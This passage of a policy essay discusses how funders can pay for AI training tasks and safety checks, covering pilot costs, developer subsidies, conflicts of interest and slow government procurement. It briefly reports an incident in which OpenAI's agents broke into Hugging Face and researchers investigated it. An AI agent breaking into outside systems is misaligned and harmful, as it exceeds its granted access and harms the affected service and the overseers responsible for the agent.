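Suppose a funder has 12 proposals costing $5 million each, and 3 of them would succeed. Funding them all would cost $60 million, or $20 million per success. If the funder first ran a $200,000 pilot for each proposal, and the pilots ruled out 6 of the 9 failures and none of the good projects, the pilots and the remaining 6 projects would cost $32.4 million, or $10.8 million per success. Real pilots take time and will reject some good projects. But even if these pilots rejected one of the three good projects, each success would still cost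 less than $20 million.

### Subsidy, capture and slow procurement

Free training tasks give AI companies a better product at a charity's or taxpayer's expense. Many of these companies could easily afford the tasks themselves. For example, $5 million worth of tasks would be less than 0.03% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. If OpenAI was going to buy the tasks anyway, giving them away would waste the funder's money.

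A funder could make the developer pay part of the price of each task. A developer that won't pay $200 towards a $1,000 task is unlikely to spend $2,400 training on it. A developer willing to pay the full $1,000 doesn't need help, but developers will understate what a task is worth to them once they know that a funder will pay the rest. The funder could therefore limit the offer to tasks that vendors have already tried and failed to sell. It could also ask for something in return, such as cheap access to the trained model for hospitals and water companies.

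Developers could also pay into a shared fund that someone else manages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, financed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. This spreads the cost among the companies that benefit, but they contribute voluntarily and the fund is small.

Such arrangements make it easier for developers to influence what gets funded. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to a British government announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends even more directly on the company, in which it holds a stake that Entrevue puts at around $250 billion. The foundation might avoid paying for a benchmark that made OpenAI's models look dangerous,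 even if nobody told it to.

According to TNW, money from AI company shares could soon add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but if the shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will fall too. This may happen just when the checks matter most, which seems especially likely if a serious AI accident causes the fall. Long grants paid in advance would help, as would donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grantees want most of their money to come from other funders, and that each dollar they raise elsewhere can allow its main donor to give about one dollar more.

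Philanthropy can be useful despite these conflicts. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that it can build safeguards faster than government, and that AI companies shouldn't simply regulate themselves. Redwood Research already had its grant when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its chief scientist could join METR's researchers at OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. Funders can reduce these conflicts by having someone with no stake in an AI company choose the projects and hold the secret tests.

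Government money often arrives slowly. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed to applicants on 10 September, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch. It said a second round was coming, but a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, according to the project's website. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million in 2025 and aimed to decide on each application within about two months.

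If a government takes seven months to choose a team and the team takes six more to build the tasks, the specification will be 13 months old by delivery. If the complexity needed doubles every six to eight months, as Halluminate's chief executive estimated, tasks that met the specification would be only a quarter to a third as complex as needed. A contract could avoid this by setting a target pass rate for the best model available at delivery, instead of describing the tasks in detail. Governments could also concentrate on slower work that only they can do, such as collecting records of break-ins, and leave foundations to commission tasks that have to keep up with the latest models.
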